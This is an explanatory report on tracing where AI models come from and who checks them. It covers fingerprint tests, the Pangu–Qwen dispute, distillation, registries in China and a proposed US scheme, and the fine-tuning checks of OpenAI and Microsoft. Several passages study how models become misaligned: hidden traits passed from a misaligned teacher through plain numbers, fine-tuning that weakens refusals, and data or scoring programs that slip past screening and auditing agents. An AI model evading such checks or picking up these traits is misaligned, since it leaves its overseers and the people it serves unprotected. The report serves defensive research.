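An investigator who can inspect the internal states of both models can compare how they represent a harmful request. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) record a model's internal state after harmful prompts and after harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result, called a refusal vector, is a direction in the model's internal space. Two vectors with the same direction have a similarity of 1, while vectors from unrelated models score close to 0.

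The method matched all 76 derivatives in the main test to the right one of six model families. Two earlier methods that use a model's internals also got all 48 cases right in a smaller comparison, which suggests that picking a family from a short list is fairly easy once an investigator has access to the internals. Rejecting models from outside the list matters more in practice. A threshold of 0.2 did this correctly, but the team tested it on only eight independently trained models.

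There is much less evidence for image generators. In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish adaptations of a known model from unrelated models using only the images each produced. Given one adaptation and one unrelated model, their method would rank the two correctly about 86% of the time, but they tested only five of each.

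| Test | Access needed | Tested on | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Both sets of weights | 21 models, 210 pairs | Found all 69 related pairs | Same architecture only |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | A's training data in order, many queries to B | Over 40 derivatives | p of at most about 10^-8 in all but six cases | Few outsiders have the data |
| Xu and Sheng | Internal states of both models | 76 derivatives | All matched to the right family | Weak after pruning |
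| Nikolić and colleagues | Text from all models | Over 600 models, up to 4 billion weights | 90–95% of matches correct, 80–90% of descendants found | Depends on the choice of controls |
| Qiu and colleagues | Text from all models | 455 models, up to 3 billion weights | Both ancestors found 96% of the time among 50 candidates | No guarantee against innocent matches |
| Zhang and colleagues | A's token probabilities, text from B | 770 pairs from 56 models | 87.8% found at 1% false positives | Few unrelated pairs |
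| Wu and colleagues | Likeliest next tokens from both | 32 models | True base in the top two for five out of five | Shared data looks like descent |

### After fine-tuning, merging and compression

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves most of these signals detectable. In Xu and Sheng's tests, the refusal vectors of fully fine-tuned models had similarities of 0.68 to 0.93 with those of their base models. Models adapted with LoRA mostly scored higher.

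Merging weakened the signal more, to between 0.67 and 0.79, still well above the near-zero scores of unrelated models. Kuditipudi and colleagues' collection also included models made by averaging several fine-tuned versions. A merged model may have two or more parents, so a method that identifies only the closest one can be correct about that parent but omit the others.

Compression barely changes the refusal vector, with similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, but it affects TokenPrint more. An 8-bit copy of one model had an overlap of 0.92 with the original, while 4-bit copies of two models scored 0.85 and 0.82. The two most similar distinct models in the study, a Qwen model and its instruction-tuned version, scored 0.81. An investigator using TokenPrint could therefore recognise the family of a heavily compressed model but have trouble telling whether anyone had also fine-tuned it.

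Pruning, which removes some of the weights, reduces the similarity between refusal vectors the most. The refusal vector of a pruned Llama model had a similarity of only about 0.3 to those of other models from the same base. Zhu and colleagues' second test handled pruned models well, but it needs the weights of both models.

These results mostly concern people who were not trying to hide a model's descent. Nikolić and colleagues and the Stemma team both exclude opponents who adapt a model to evade the test. Removing a model's safeguards, which people often do for reasons unrelated to hiding its descent, lowers its refusal vector's similarity score to about 0.5. A clear match is therefore stronger evidence of descent than a failed match is of independence.

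### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis alleging that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) says that Huawei had probably used upcycling, in which a developer reuses an ordinary model's weights to build a larger mixture-of-experts model.

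The group measured how widely the weights spread around their average in each layer's four attention matrices, the parts of a model that relate words to one another. This gave four curves for each model, running from the first layer to the last. Pangu's curves correlated with Qwen's at 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

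The method found similar curves in models with a documented common history, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba made by upcycling. But Yoon and colleagues give no false-positive rate, and their twelve models make only 66 pairs. Some pairs of Qwen models reached about 0.9, which the group attributes to natural variation among models from one developer, so 0.927 looks less exceptional. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a curve across dozens of layers contains far fewer independent observations than it has layers.

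Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The critics had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab replied that it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The notice is decent evidence that Huawei reused some code, but a company can reuse code and still train its own weights.

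HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survived. The deletion is weak evidence about who was right.

Better evidence was available, because both companies had published their weights. Zhu and colleagues' second test works on models with different architectures and has been tried on unrelated pairs. A strong match would have been hard for Huawei to explain, but a weak one would not have cleared the company, since Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, more than seventeen times the longest further training in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison. Huawei could have supported its own account by releasing early checkpoints and enough of its training records for an outsider to repeat a few training steps from the random starting weights.

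The published fingerprint justified asking Huawei for those records. It was too weak to establish that the company had copied the weights.

### Distillation

A developer can also build on another model without having its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent if they start from different random weights, so their test would correctly report no common origin even if all the student's training data came from the teacher.

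Tests of answers don't reliably identify the teacher either. DeepSeek made the five models in the TokenPrint study by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on text from its own much larger R1 model. TokenPrint placed all five near their Qwen or Llama relatives. One model's closest match was another R1 student made from a different Qwen model, with an overlap of 0.47, compared with 0.46 for its own base. The shared teacher might explain this, but the difference is far too small to support an accusation.

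Distillation is now a subject of dispute between governments. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

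Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competitors in their terms. A particular case is hard to prove because the web now contains so much AI-written text that a model can pick up another model's phrases without anyone intending to copy it. A provider's logs of accounts, payments and unusual volumes of requests are probably better evidence than any similarity score. But the logs show who collected the answers, not who trained on them, and outsiders usually have to take the provider's word for what they contain.

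### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that are invisible in the training data, an effect Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning. Their experiment with a misaligned teacher, described at the start, was one of a series, the simplest of which involved owls.

The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in a fixed format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction did not have this effect, and neither did showing the fresh model the instructed model's numbers in a prompt.

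The effect again depended on a shared base model, which suggests that the numbers contain no message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any subject, also moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's, or at least no further away. The proof covers only one such step, but real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps.

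They showed the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a few extra outputs with no meaning and trained a teacher on digits. They then trained a student, which started from the same random weights as the teacher, to copy only the meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student then correctly identified more than half of the digits in a standard test, although it had never seen a digit in training.

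The risk of passing on hidden traits is greatest when a company uses one derivative to write training data for another derivative of the same base. This is a natural way to work for a company that has settled on one base model.

### Should a certificate list the models that wrote the training data?

A certificate that covers only the chain of weights would not record which model wrote the training data. If the hospital's supplier had used a badly behaved Llama derivative to write practice consultations, and then fine-tuned another Llama model on them, the certificate could correctly list the base model and the dataset's hash without revealing the problem. If someone later found the fault in the model that wrote the consultations, the hospital would have no way to learn that its assistant might share it.

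There are good objections to a complete list. Nobody can name every model that contributed to text gathered from the web. A developer may not want to admit that it trained on a competitor's output, especially if the training broke a contract. An entry for a teacher model would also be hard to check, since the tests that identify a base model are poor at identifying a teacher. And a customer of a closed model often doesn't know its base, or even whether the provider changed the model between batches of requests.

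These are reasons to limit the requirement to data that a developer deliberately generated. The developer knows which model it used and can record the model's name and version, its base model if known, the share of training examples it produced, and a hash of those examples. For a closed model, the name of the service and the dates of use would have to suffice. For text from the web, the developer could state that it may include AI output of unknown origin.

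The base model should have its own field because, given Cloud and colleagues' results, a base shared by teacher and student is the clearest warning sign of hidden traits. A different base is only partly reassuring, since a student can still learn bad advice that appears openly in its teacher's answers.

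## Registries: who issues certificates and who checks them

A provenance certificate has little effect unless someone demands it, checks it against the model and penalises a supplier whose certificate is missing or false. Many industries do this with a registry, an official list of products and the people responsible for them. China keeps one for generative AI services offered to the public, and researchers have proposed a different kind for the most powerful models.

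### Issuers, checkpoints and penalties

The developer usually knows best what went into a model but has the most to gain from leaving things out. An outside auditor has less reason to lie but often depends on the developer for payment and access to records. A government agency can compel disclosure but needs staff who understand what it receives.

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should run registries themselves and outsource as little as possible. They note that reliance on credit-rating agencies contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis, and that investigators traced some of Boeing's recent failures to shortcomings in how it certified its aircraft. Both examples involve judging whether a product is sound. Storing hashes and signatures takes little judgement, so a private body could probably do that part safely.

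Which models escape checking depends on who checks the certificates. A hub such as Hugging Face could refuse any upload that lacks a signature or a named base model, which would reach a huge number of publishers. However, a supplier could bypass the hub by sending its model file directly to a hospital. A cloud provider could ask for a certificate before running a customer's weights, but this would not cover a hospital that uses its own machines. Buyers could check every model sold, including in private sales, but they may not know what to look for. A regulator can demand training records that nobody else gets to see, but only from as many companies as it has the inspectors to cover.

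McKernon and colleagues would put most of the burden on buyers. Companies that use a frontier model would have to confirm that its developer had registered it, much as American employers verify that a new employee may work in the country. McKernon and colleagues expect this to work best between businesses, where a large customer can insist on a contractual guarantee. Developers who failed to register a model would also pay a daily fine or a percentage of annual turnover.

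A fine set as a percentage of turnover would do little to deter an anonymous uploader who has no turnover, so removal from the hub is the only practical penalty. The penalty for a false record should be clearly heavier than for a missing one. If the two are equal, a supplier with a gap in its records is better off inventing something to fill it.

A registry could help most with withdrawal. The developer of a flawed base model has no list of the people who built on it, so it cannot warn them directly. A registry that recorded each model's parent could find the registered derivatives and write to the companies responsible for them.

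### The 2024 proposal for frontier models

McKernon and colleagues want each national government to keep a registry of frontier models, with no licence or safety standard attached. Developers would have to register any model that met one of four conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 weights active at a time
- at least 10^23 operations, plus training mainly on data from a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a demonstrated ability to make work in that field easier.

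The team chose these example figures to exclude every model released before January 2024.

Each entry would list the developer's contact details, the model's size and general design, its training compute, the amount and type of data, security measures, test results, intended uses and whether the weights are open. It would also show whether the model was on the market or had been recalled. The proposal's summary includes the provenance of training data too, but the detailed recommendation leaves out data sources at first, because developers guard them and would resist disclosing them.

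Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The team decided against earlier registration for now, because developers cannot report a model's final compute or abilities during training, and many models are never released.

A developer could group similar models, including fine-tuned versions, into a family with one registry entry, described by the most capable member on each measure. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded that member by, for example, 20% in size, compute, data or a tested dangerous ability, or if it came out two or three years (the proposal gives both figures) after the first registration. For any other version, the developer would report only the name. To discourage developers from putting everything in one family, all members would have to have the same security requirements and the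 same open or closed status.

This rule would miss most of the changes that matter for safety. Suppose someone fine-tunes a registered model of 400 billion weights on 8,000 medical consultations of 500 tokens each. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this takes about 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the compute threshold. The model's size stays the same. Its results on a test of dangerous abilities might not change either, since a model can become more willing to help with harmful requests without becoming more capable. The registry would record only the derivative's name.

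The families also suit a single company's product line better than a model that a series of outsiders modify. If a supplier changes another company's registered model, the proposal leaves it unclear which of the two should report the new version. The recommended entry also lacks a hash of the weights, so a buyer who found the right name could not tell whether their file was the registered one. Including each version's hash and its parent's hash would take two lines, which fits the team's aim of asking for as little as possible.

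The hospital would gain little from this registry. A model of 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the main threshold, so neither it nor its derivatives would normally be listed. Even if a model were listed, the public could confirm only that the developer had registered it. The team would keep the rest confidential, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because test results could help someone misuse the model.

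### Filing and registration in China

China's system covers far smaller models because its requirements depend on the service a company offers rather than the compute behind it. Interim rules in force since August 2023 require assessment and registration of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public. A company with such a service normally completes a filing (*bei'an*) with the national internet regulator. An application that directly calls an already filed model needs only a lighter registration (*dengji*) with the local office.

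The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026. At the end of 2025, the totals since April 2024 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in those ten months. These figures do not equal the number of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

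The notice also requires applications to display the name of the model they use and its filing or launch number, prominently or on the product's details page. A user can then trace an application to a filed model, at least by name.

### The route for fine-tuned and self-hosted models

Neither the notice nor the national standard that supports the system, GB/T 45654-2025, specifies whether a fine-tuned model needs registration or a full filing. The notice reserves registration for applications that "directly call" a filed model through an API or by other means. A company that has changed the weights is no longer calling the filed model, so the wording suggests that it needs a full filing.

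Sabio (2026) reads the rules the same way in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. Sabio writes for AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with these procedures, so the guide is evidence of practice but has no legal authority.

| What the company does | Likely route, according to Sabio |
|---|---|
| Calls a filed model, with its own prompts and interface | Registration |
| Gives an unchanged filed model documents to consult | Possibly registration, after asking the local office |
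| Hosts an open-weight model itself for public use | Full filing |
| Fine-tunes a model, including with LoRA, or merges or distils models | Full filing |
| Uses an overseas model that nobody has filed in China | Full filing |
| Serves only its own staff | Generally neither |

The self-hosting row is the least certain. If a company runs an exact copy of a filed open-weight model on its own servers, the phrase "other means" could arguably cover it. Provinces set their own forms and tests, so two local offices might decide the same case differently.

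A full filing takes much more work, because provincial and then national authorities review the training data and the model's development in detail. The standard counts data used to optimise a model after its initial training as training data, so a firm that fine-tunes a model must check its fine-tuning data for illegal content too. It must also inspect the model for backdoors and repeat its own safety assessment after important updates. A small firm could avoid much of this by calling a filed model without modifying it, so it has a strong reason not to fine-tune.

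### The ban on unfiled base models

An earlier document did restrict the choice of base model. In February 2024, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards barred companies from building public services on third-party foundation models that were not registered with the authorities, though it exempted research and development. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains that the document had no legal force, but companies had good reason to follow it because it was the only detailed official guide to the required security assessments.

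GB/T 45654-2025, which grew out of the same document and took effect on 1 November 2025, omits that ban. The full English text, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), contains no clause against unfiled base models. It recommends only that a service with a user interface disclose which foundation model it uses, and assessors may treat that item as optional. A company still cannot take the lighter route with an unfiled model. A local office might also object to one during a full filing, though it could no longer cite a rule in the national standard.

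An application that calls a filed model has to name it, but a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and files the result can display its own model's name and number without disclosing the base model. Officials may learn the base model from the filing documents, but users and buyers may not know which model the company modified.

### Enforcement

In April 2026 the regulator began a four-month campaign against misuse of AI. Its targets included missing filings and poor safety management of open-source models, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that by early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) says all of them were removed, which is stronger than the Chinese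 wording. The total covers every kind of violation, including poor content filtering and missing labels on AI-made images, so it can't be used to work out how many products lacked a filing.

Much of the checking happens on private platforms. During the campaign, Huawei's app store began reviewing filings. A year earlier, Shanghai's internet office had directed fifteen large platforms to remove unfiled AI products and unauthorised face and voice cloning, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. An app store can keep a product from most phone users without a court case, but it has no control over weights that one company sends to another.

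The police have since inspected services that had already passed the entry check by completing a filing or registration. IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) summarises their findings, published on 6 December 2026. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of training data. One leading developer had left the training and qualifications of its data labellers entirely to a contractor and knew nothing about them. The police may have picked companies they already suspected, so the percentage may not hold for the whole registry.

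Many companies also believed that the base model's filing covered their own application. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, the police replied that anyone who offers a service to the public must register and assess it independently, and that a filing does not prove safety. The hospital's supplier made much the same mistake with the original developer's test results.

### Tracing models and censoring them

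The system is also a tool of censorship. The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes inciting subversion of state power and harming the national image. Its reference method calls for a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in that category. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions that officials consider unacceptable. It should refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by training a model to avoid politics.

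Tracing requires only a responsible company, a number for each model and a link from each application to the model it calls. A government could adopt those parts without any rule about political speech.

It would have to change the scope, though. China's duty depends on whether a service could sway the public, which suits controlling information much better than preventing accidents. The duty would cover a public chatbot that writes song lyrics, but generally not an assistant that only a hospital's own staff use, however badly its supplier had damaged its safeguards.

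### Barring models by origin

Governments are large buyers of software, and some refuse certain models because of where they come from. In January 2025, Texas governor Greg Abbott banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app from government-issued devices. China's 2024 ban on unregistered base models could have had a similar effect on American models. Geopolitechs expected it to hurt the many Chinese start-ups that relied on Meta's Llama 2.

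An app is easy to identify, but DeepSeek also publishes weights, and an agency that runs them on its own servers is not using the app. The state could cover such cases with a procurement rule against DeepSeek's models, but it would then have to decide which derivatives count. DeepSeek has fine-tuned Llama models on answers from its R1 model, so even a model that DeepSeek released can have an American base.

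| Model offered to the agency | Rule against a DeepSeek base model | Rule against models DeepSeek released | Rule against fine-tuning on DeepSeek's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, fine-tuned by an American firm on its own data | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Llama, fine-tuned by DeepSeek on R1's answers | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Llama, fine-tuned by an American firm on R1's answers | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

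The right rule depends on what the agency fears. If it worries that staff will send confidential text to a company in China, banning the app and DeepSeek's own online service is enough, and a copy of the weights on a secured government server is no problem. If it worries about backdoors, it has to check everyone who has changed the weights. A rule that checks only the original base model would allow DeepSeek's version of Llama, and one that checks only the last modifier would allow a copy of R1 fine-tuned for a few hours in Texas.

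The rule against training on DeepSeek's answers is the hardest to justify and to enforce. Subliminal learning from R1 is unlikely in a model with a different base, such as Llama. Tests of descent are poor at identifying a teacher model, so the agency would mostly have to take the supplier's word.

To protect against backdoors, the agency could require a signed record of every model in the chain and reject any chain in which a barred company had altered the weights. If it had the model files, it could check the stated base with a test like the one Zhu and colleagues devised. That test might miss a small change by a barred company in the middle of the chain, so the agency would still need each intermediate version, or at least a supplier with something to lose by lying.

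## How developers control the fine-tuning of closed models

The developer of a closed model makes every derivative itself, at a customer's request and on machines it controls, so it already knows the parent model, the training data and the customer. An agency that bars certain base models needs records or tests to establish which model a derivative came from, because other people made the changes elsewhere. If the hospital's supplier used a closed model, it would upload its consultation records and get back the name of a model it could send questions to.

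OpenAI and Microsoft describe their checks on fine-tuning in public guides. OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service in stages since May 2026, so few customers will go through its checks again. Those checks still show what a hosted service can do.

### Identifying the customer

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask a business for its registered name and address, a tax or registration number, and official documents, which it can compare with public records. It may also ask for a person's physical government ID and a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to return under a new company name.

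OpenAI launched reinforcement fine-tuning for verified organisations only, while any paying customer could fine-tune GPT-4.1 nano on ordinary examples, according to McKay's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a program that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

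Verification can stop a fake company or a known offender, but not a genuine company with bad data. OpenAI would have learned little from it about the hospital's supplier, except that the supplier exists. Honest customers have to complete paperwork and sometimes lose access. OpenAI does not explain individual refusals or override them manually, and rejected applicants can retry or appeal only where OpenAI offers that option.

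Microsoft hosts many of OpenAI's models on its own cloud service and adds a check inside the customer's organisation. An ordinary user can train a model, but only someone with an owner's role can deploy it, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. If the hospital's supplier had divided these roles, a second person would at least have had a chance to ask about safety tests.

### Screening the data

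The supplier next uploads a file of example conversations, which can be small. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. A person could read a file that size in an afternoon, but both companies use automatic filters.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a filter that looks for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If the filter finds material above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. Microsoft then sends the customer a message listing the categories and doesn't charge for the job. OpenAI screens files for reinforcement fine-tuning when the customer starts a job, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. Large files take longer to screen, but once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without delay.

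A filter of this kind can catch someone who uploads a few hundred answers to plainly dangerous questions, but it can also block customers with legitimate data. Records from a psychiatric ward, for example, contain a great deal about self-harm and violence. Microsoft does not let customers adjust the thresholds, so a supplier with a good reason to use such text might have to remove the cases its assistant most needs to learn from.

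The filter is unlikely to catch data that look harmless. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and because outsiders can't download that model's weights, a hosted service must have accepted their file. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, but their medical consultations contained nothing a filter should have blocked either. Research has also shown that people can deliberately evade data screening.

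Screening the data reveals even less in reinforcement fine-tuning. The training file mostly contains questions, and the model writes its own answers during training. What it learns depends heavily on the customer's scoring program, so a customer could pair harmless questions with a program that rewards reckless answers. The provider would have to examine that program too, or rely on testing the fine-tuned model.

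### Testing the result

The provider then trains the model on its own machines and tests it before the customer can use it. OpenAI assesses each finished model in 13 categories, which include harassment, hate, propaganda, violence, sexual content, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. It has a pass threshold for each category and blocks the model if too many answers fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks it if the rate of harmful answers is too high, again without charging for the training.

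These tests can catch damage that data screening misses, because they measure what the model does. How much they catch depends on the thresholds, which OpenAI's guide does not give. If the supplier's training weakened the model's refusals as much as the training by Seth and colleagues did, the hospital would want to know even if the model still passed. A provider could easily report the base model's score next to the derivative's.

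None of the 13 categories measures whether medical advice is correct, and OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations. Fixed tests can also miss the kind of conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. A provider is more likely than most testers to find such a fault because it has the training file and can write questions that resemble it.

An honest customer can also fail safety tests for reasons unrelated to its model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a model based on GPT-4.1 mini failed the tests. The customer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data, settings and random seed, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this, and advised waiting a day or two before resubmitting rejected jobs. The customer could not have found the fault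 alone. This is also a reason for provenance certificates to record the date and version of a safety test along with the result.

Microsoft records only whether the model is deployable and does not store the training data as part of the evaluation. That protects the patients in the supplier's records, but it leaves an investigator with very little evidence if the assistant later gives dangerous advice. Keeping the detailed scores and a hash of the training file would help the investigator without storing the patients' records.

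A provider already has most of the information a certificate needs. Microsoft, for example, names each fine-tuned OpenAI model using the base model, its version date and the training job number. If Microsoft signed that name together with the hash of the data and the test results, the hospital would have a record from a party that had seen the training, which is better evidence than the supplier's own account.

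### Auditing suspicious jobs

Providers could investigate more deeply than these fixed tests allow. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini gave an AI agent the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked it for a risk score. Their more than 1,400 audits covered five harmless fine-tuned models and eight kinds of attack that basic data screening misses. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless cases, the best version of the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks.

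Five harmless models are too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate, since real customers bring far more varied data. Even if the rate holds, its effect depends on how the provider handles flagged jobs. OpenAI's customers trained hundreds of thousands of models in the service's first seven or eight months. If honest customers ran 200,000 jobs in that time, a 1% rate would produce 2,000 false alarms, or about nine a day. A small team could review those by hand, but automatically blocking every flagged job would drive away many honest customers.

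Nearly half of the attacks would still get through. The team also found it hard to detect harmless training that subtly weakens a model's safeguards. The hospital faces this problem, because an agent that looks for malicious intent may well approve a medical assistant with weakened safeguards.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once the assistant is in use, every question from the ward passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can catch faults that the tests missed, though only after someone has asked the question. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released a dashboard that shows a business which of its end users' requests OpenAI has blocked, provided the business labels each request with a user identifier. The hospital's supplier could use it to check whether one nurse is asking odd questions or a fault is affecting everyone.

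In September OpenAI added a second kind of monitoring with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. The monitoring checks for signs of misalignment while the model carries out long tasks, and can raise an alert or stop the conversation for review. OpenAI's fine-tuning guides do not list Astra among the models that customers can train, so this newer check does not protect them from a bad derivative. Any monitoring reduces privacy, because someone else's software reads what the nurses write.

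A provider can easily withdraw a hosted model because customers access it only by name, and the provider can disable that name for everyone at once. Microsoft fine-tunes with LoRA, so the derivative is an adapter that is useless without the base model. If a base model is faulty, the provider can look up all its derivatives and withdraw them together.

Developers have the same power over honest customers, who keep their training data but not the fine-tuned model. These customers can lose the model for commercial reasons as easily as for safety ones. Microsoft charges an hourly fee for each deployed model, whether or not anyone uses it, and deletes a deployment after 15 days without a request, although the customer can deploy the same model again.

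### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By the following April, thousands of organisations had used it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). The job site Indeed had shortened its prompts by 80% because its fine-tuned model no longer needed long instructions. OpenAI predicted at the time that the vast majority of organisations would eventually develop customised models.

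OpenAI reversed course two years later and began phasing out fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never used fine-tuning. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

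OpenAI's *Deprecations*, in a version from August 2026, scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October. That left reinforcement fine-tuning, which worked only with o4-mini, without a supported model. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions are due to follow on 14 January 2027, along with all models customers have fine-tuned from them. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have eight days to use the resulting model, unless OpenAI sells them dedicated capacity for longer, which it says may be possible in some cases.

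OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, three months ahead. It says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, and it lists no such reason in the schedule. Three months is a short time for a hospital supplier to choose another model, train it, repeat the safety tests and persuade the hospital to accept the change.

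OpenAI gave commercial and technical reasons for shutting down self-serve fine-tuning, none of which concerned safety. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it therefore sees "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

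Two customers without inside information offered other explanations. One wrote in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a forum thread, that the company might be saving money. The other suggested in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that it was short of computing power. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, gives an account closer to OpenAI's own. He thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users, compared with better prompts and tools.

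OpenAI's stated reasons are plausible, since a long, well-written prompt can now do much of what Indeed needed fine-tuning for. The reasons apply less well to customers who want to change a model's behavior across thousands of cases, or to researchers, who lose a way to study how training changes a leading model.

Whatever the motive, the decision prevents anyone outside OpenAI from damaging the safeguards of its newest models through this service. But customers who still need fine-tuning may move to open-weight models, where no provider has to check their data or test the result.

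### What other companies offer

Microsoft still lets customers fine-tune several OpenAI models that OpenAI is about to retire. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft promised existing customers that they could fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the fine-tuned models until October 2027. New customers could fine-tune the three models only until Microsoft retired the base versions, which it planned to do in October 2026.

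A customer leaving OpenAI in January will therefore probably reach Microsoft too late. Even if it arrived in time, it would have to train again, because its fine-tuned model stays on OpenAI's machines. In a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) invited newcomers to bring their training data and train a new model. That model would have different weights, so the customer's old test results would not apply to it.

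The two schedules also complicate withdrawal. OpenAI will switch off GPT-4.1 about nine months before the last derivatives stop running at Microsoft. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in the model in the meantime, a recall would be possible because the weights are kept in-house, but each company hosting a copy would have to carry it out.

Microsoft is more selective with newer models. Reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was in private preview until May 2026, when Microsoft moved it to "gated" general availability, meaning customers need approval. A month later, Microsoft announced seven of its own models, called MAI, and Frontier Tuning, a method that uses reinforcement learning to adapt models to a customer's work. The Decoder's *Build 2026* reports Microsoft's claim that a version tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 at up to ten times the efficiency. Microsoft evidently disagrees that better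 prompts have made fine-tuning unnecessary.

Google offers fine-tuning of its Gemini models through its Vertex AI cloud service, and Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Sawers describes both as managed services for enterprise customers. Microsoft lets customers fine-tune four open-weight models in a public preview: Mistral's Ministral-3B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and one version each of Qwen and Llama.

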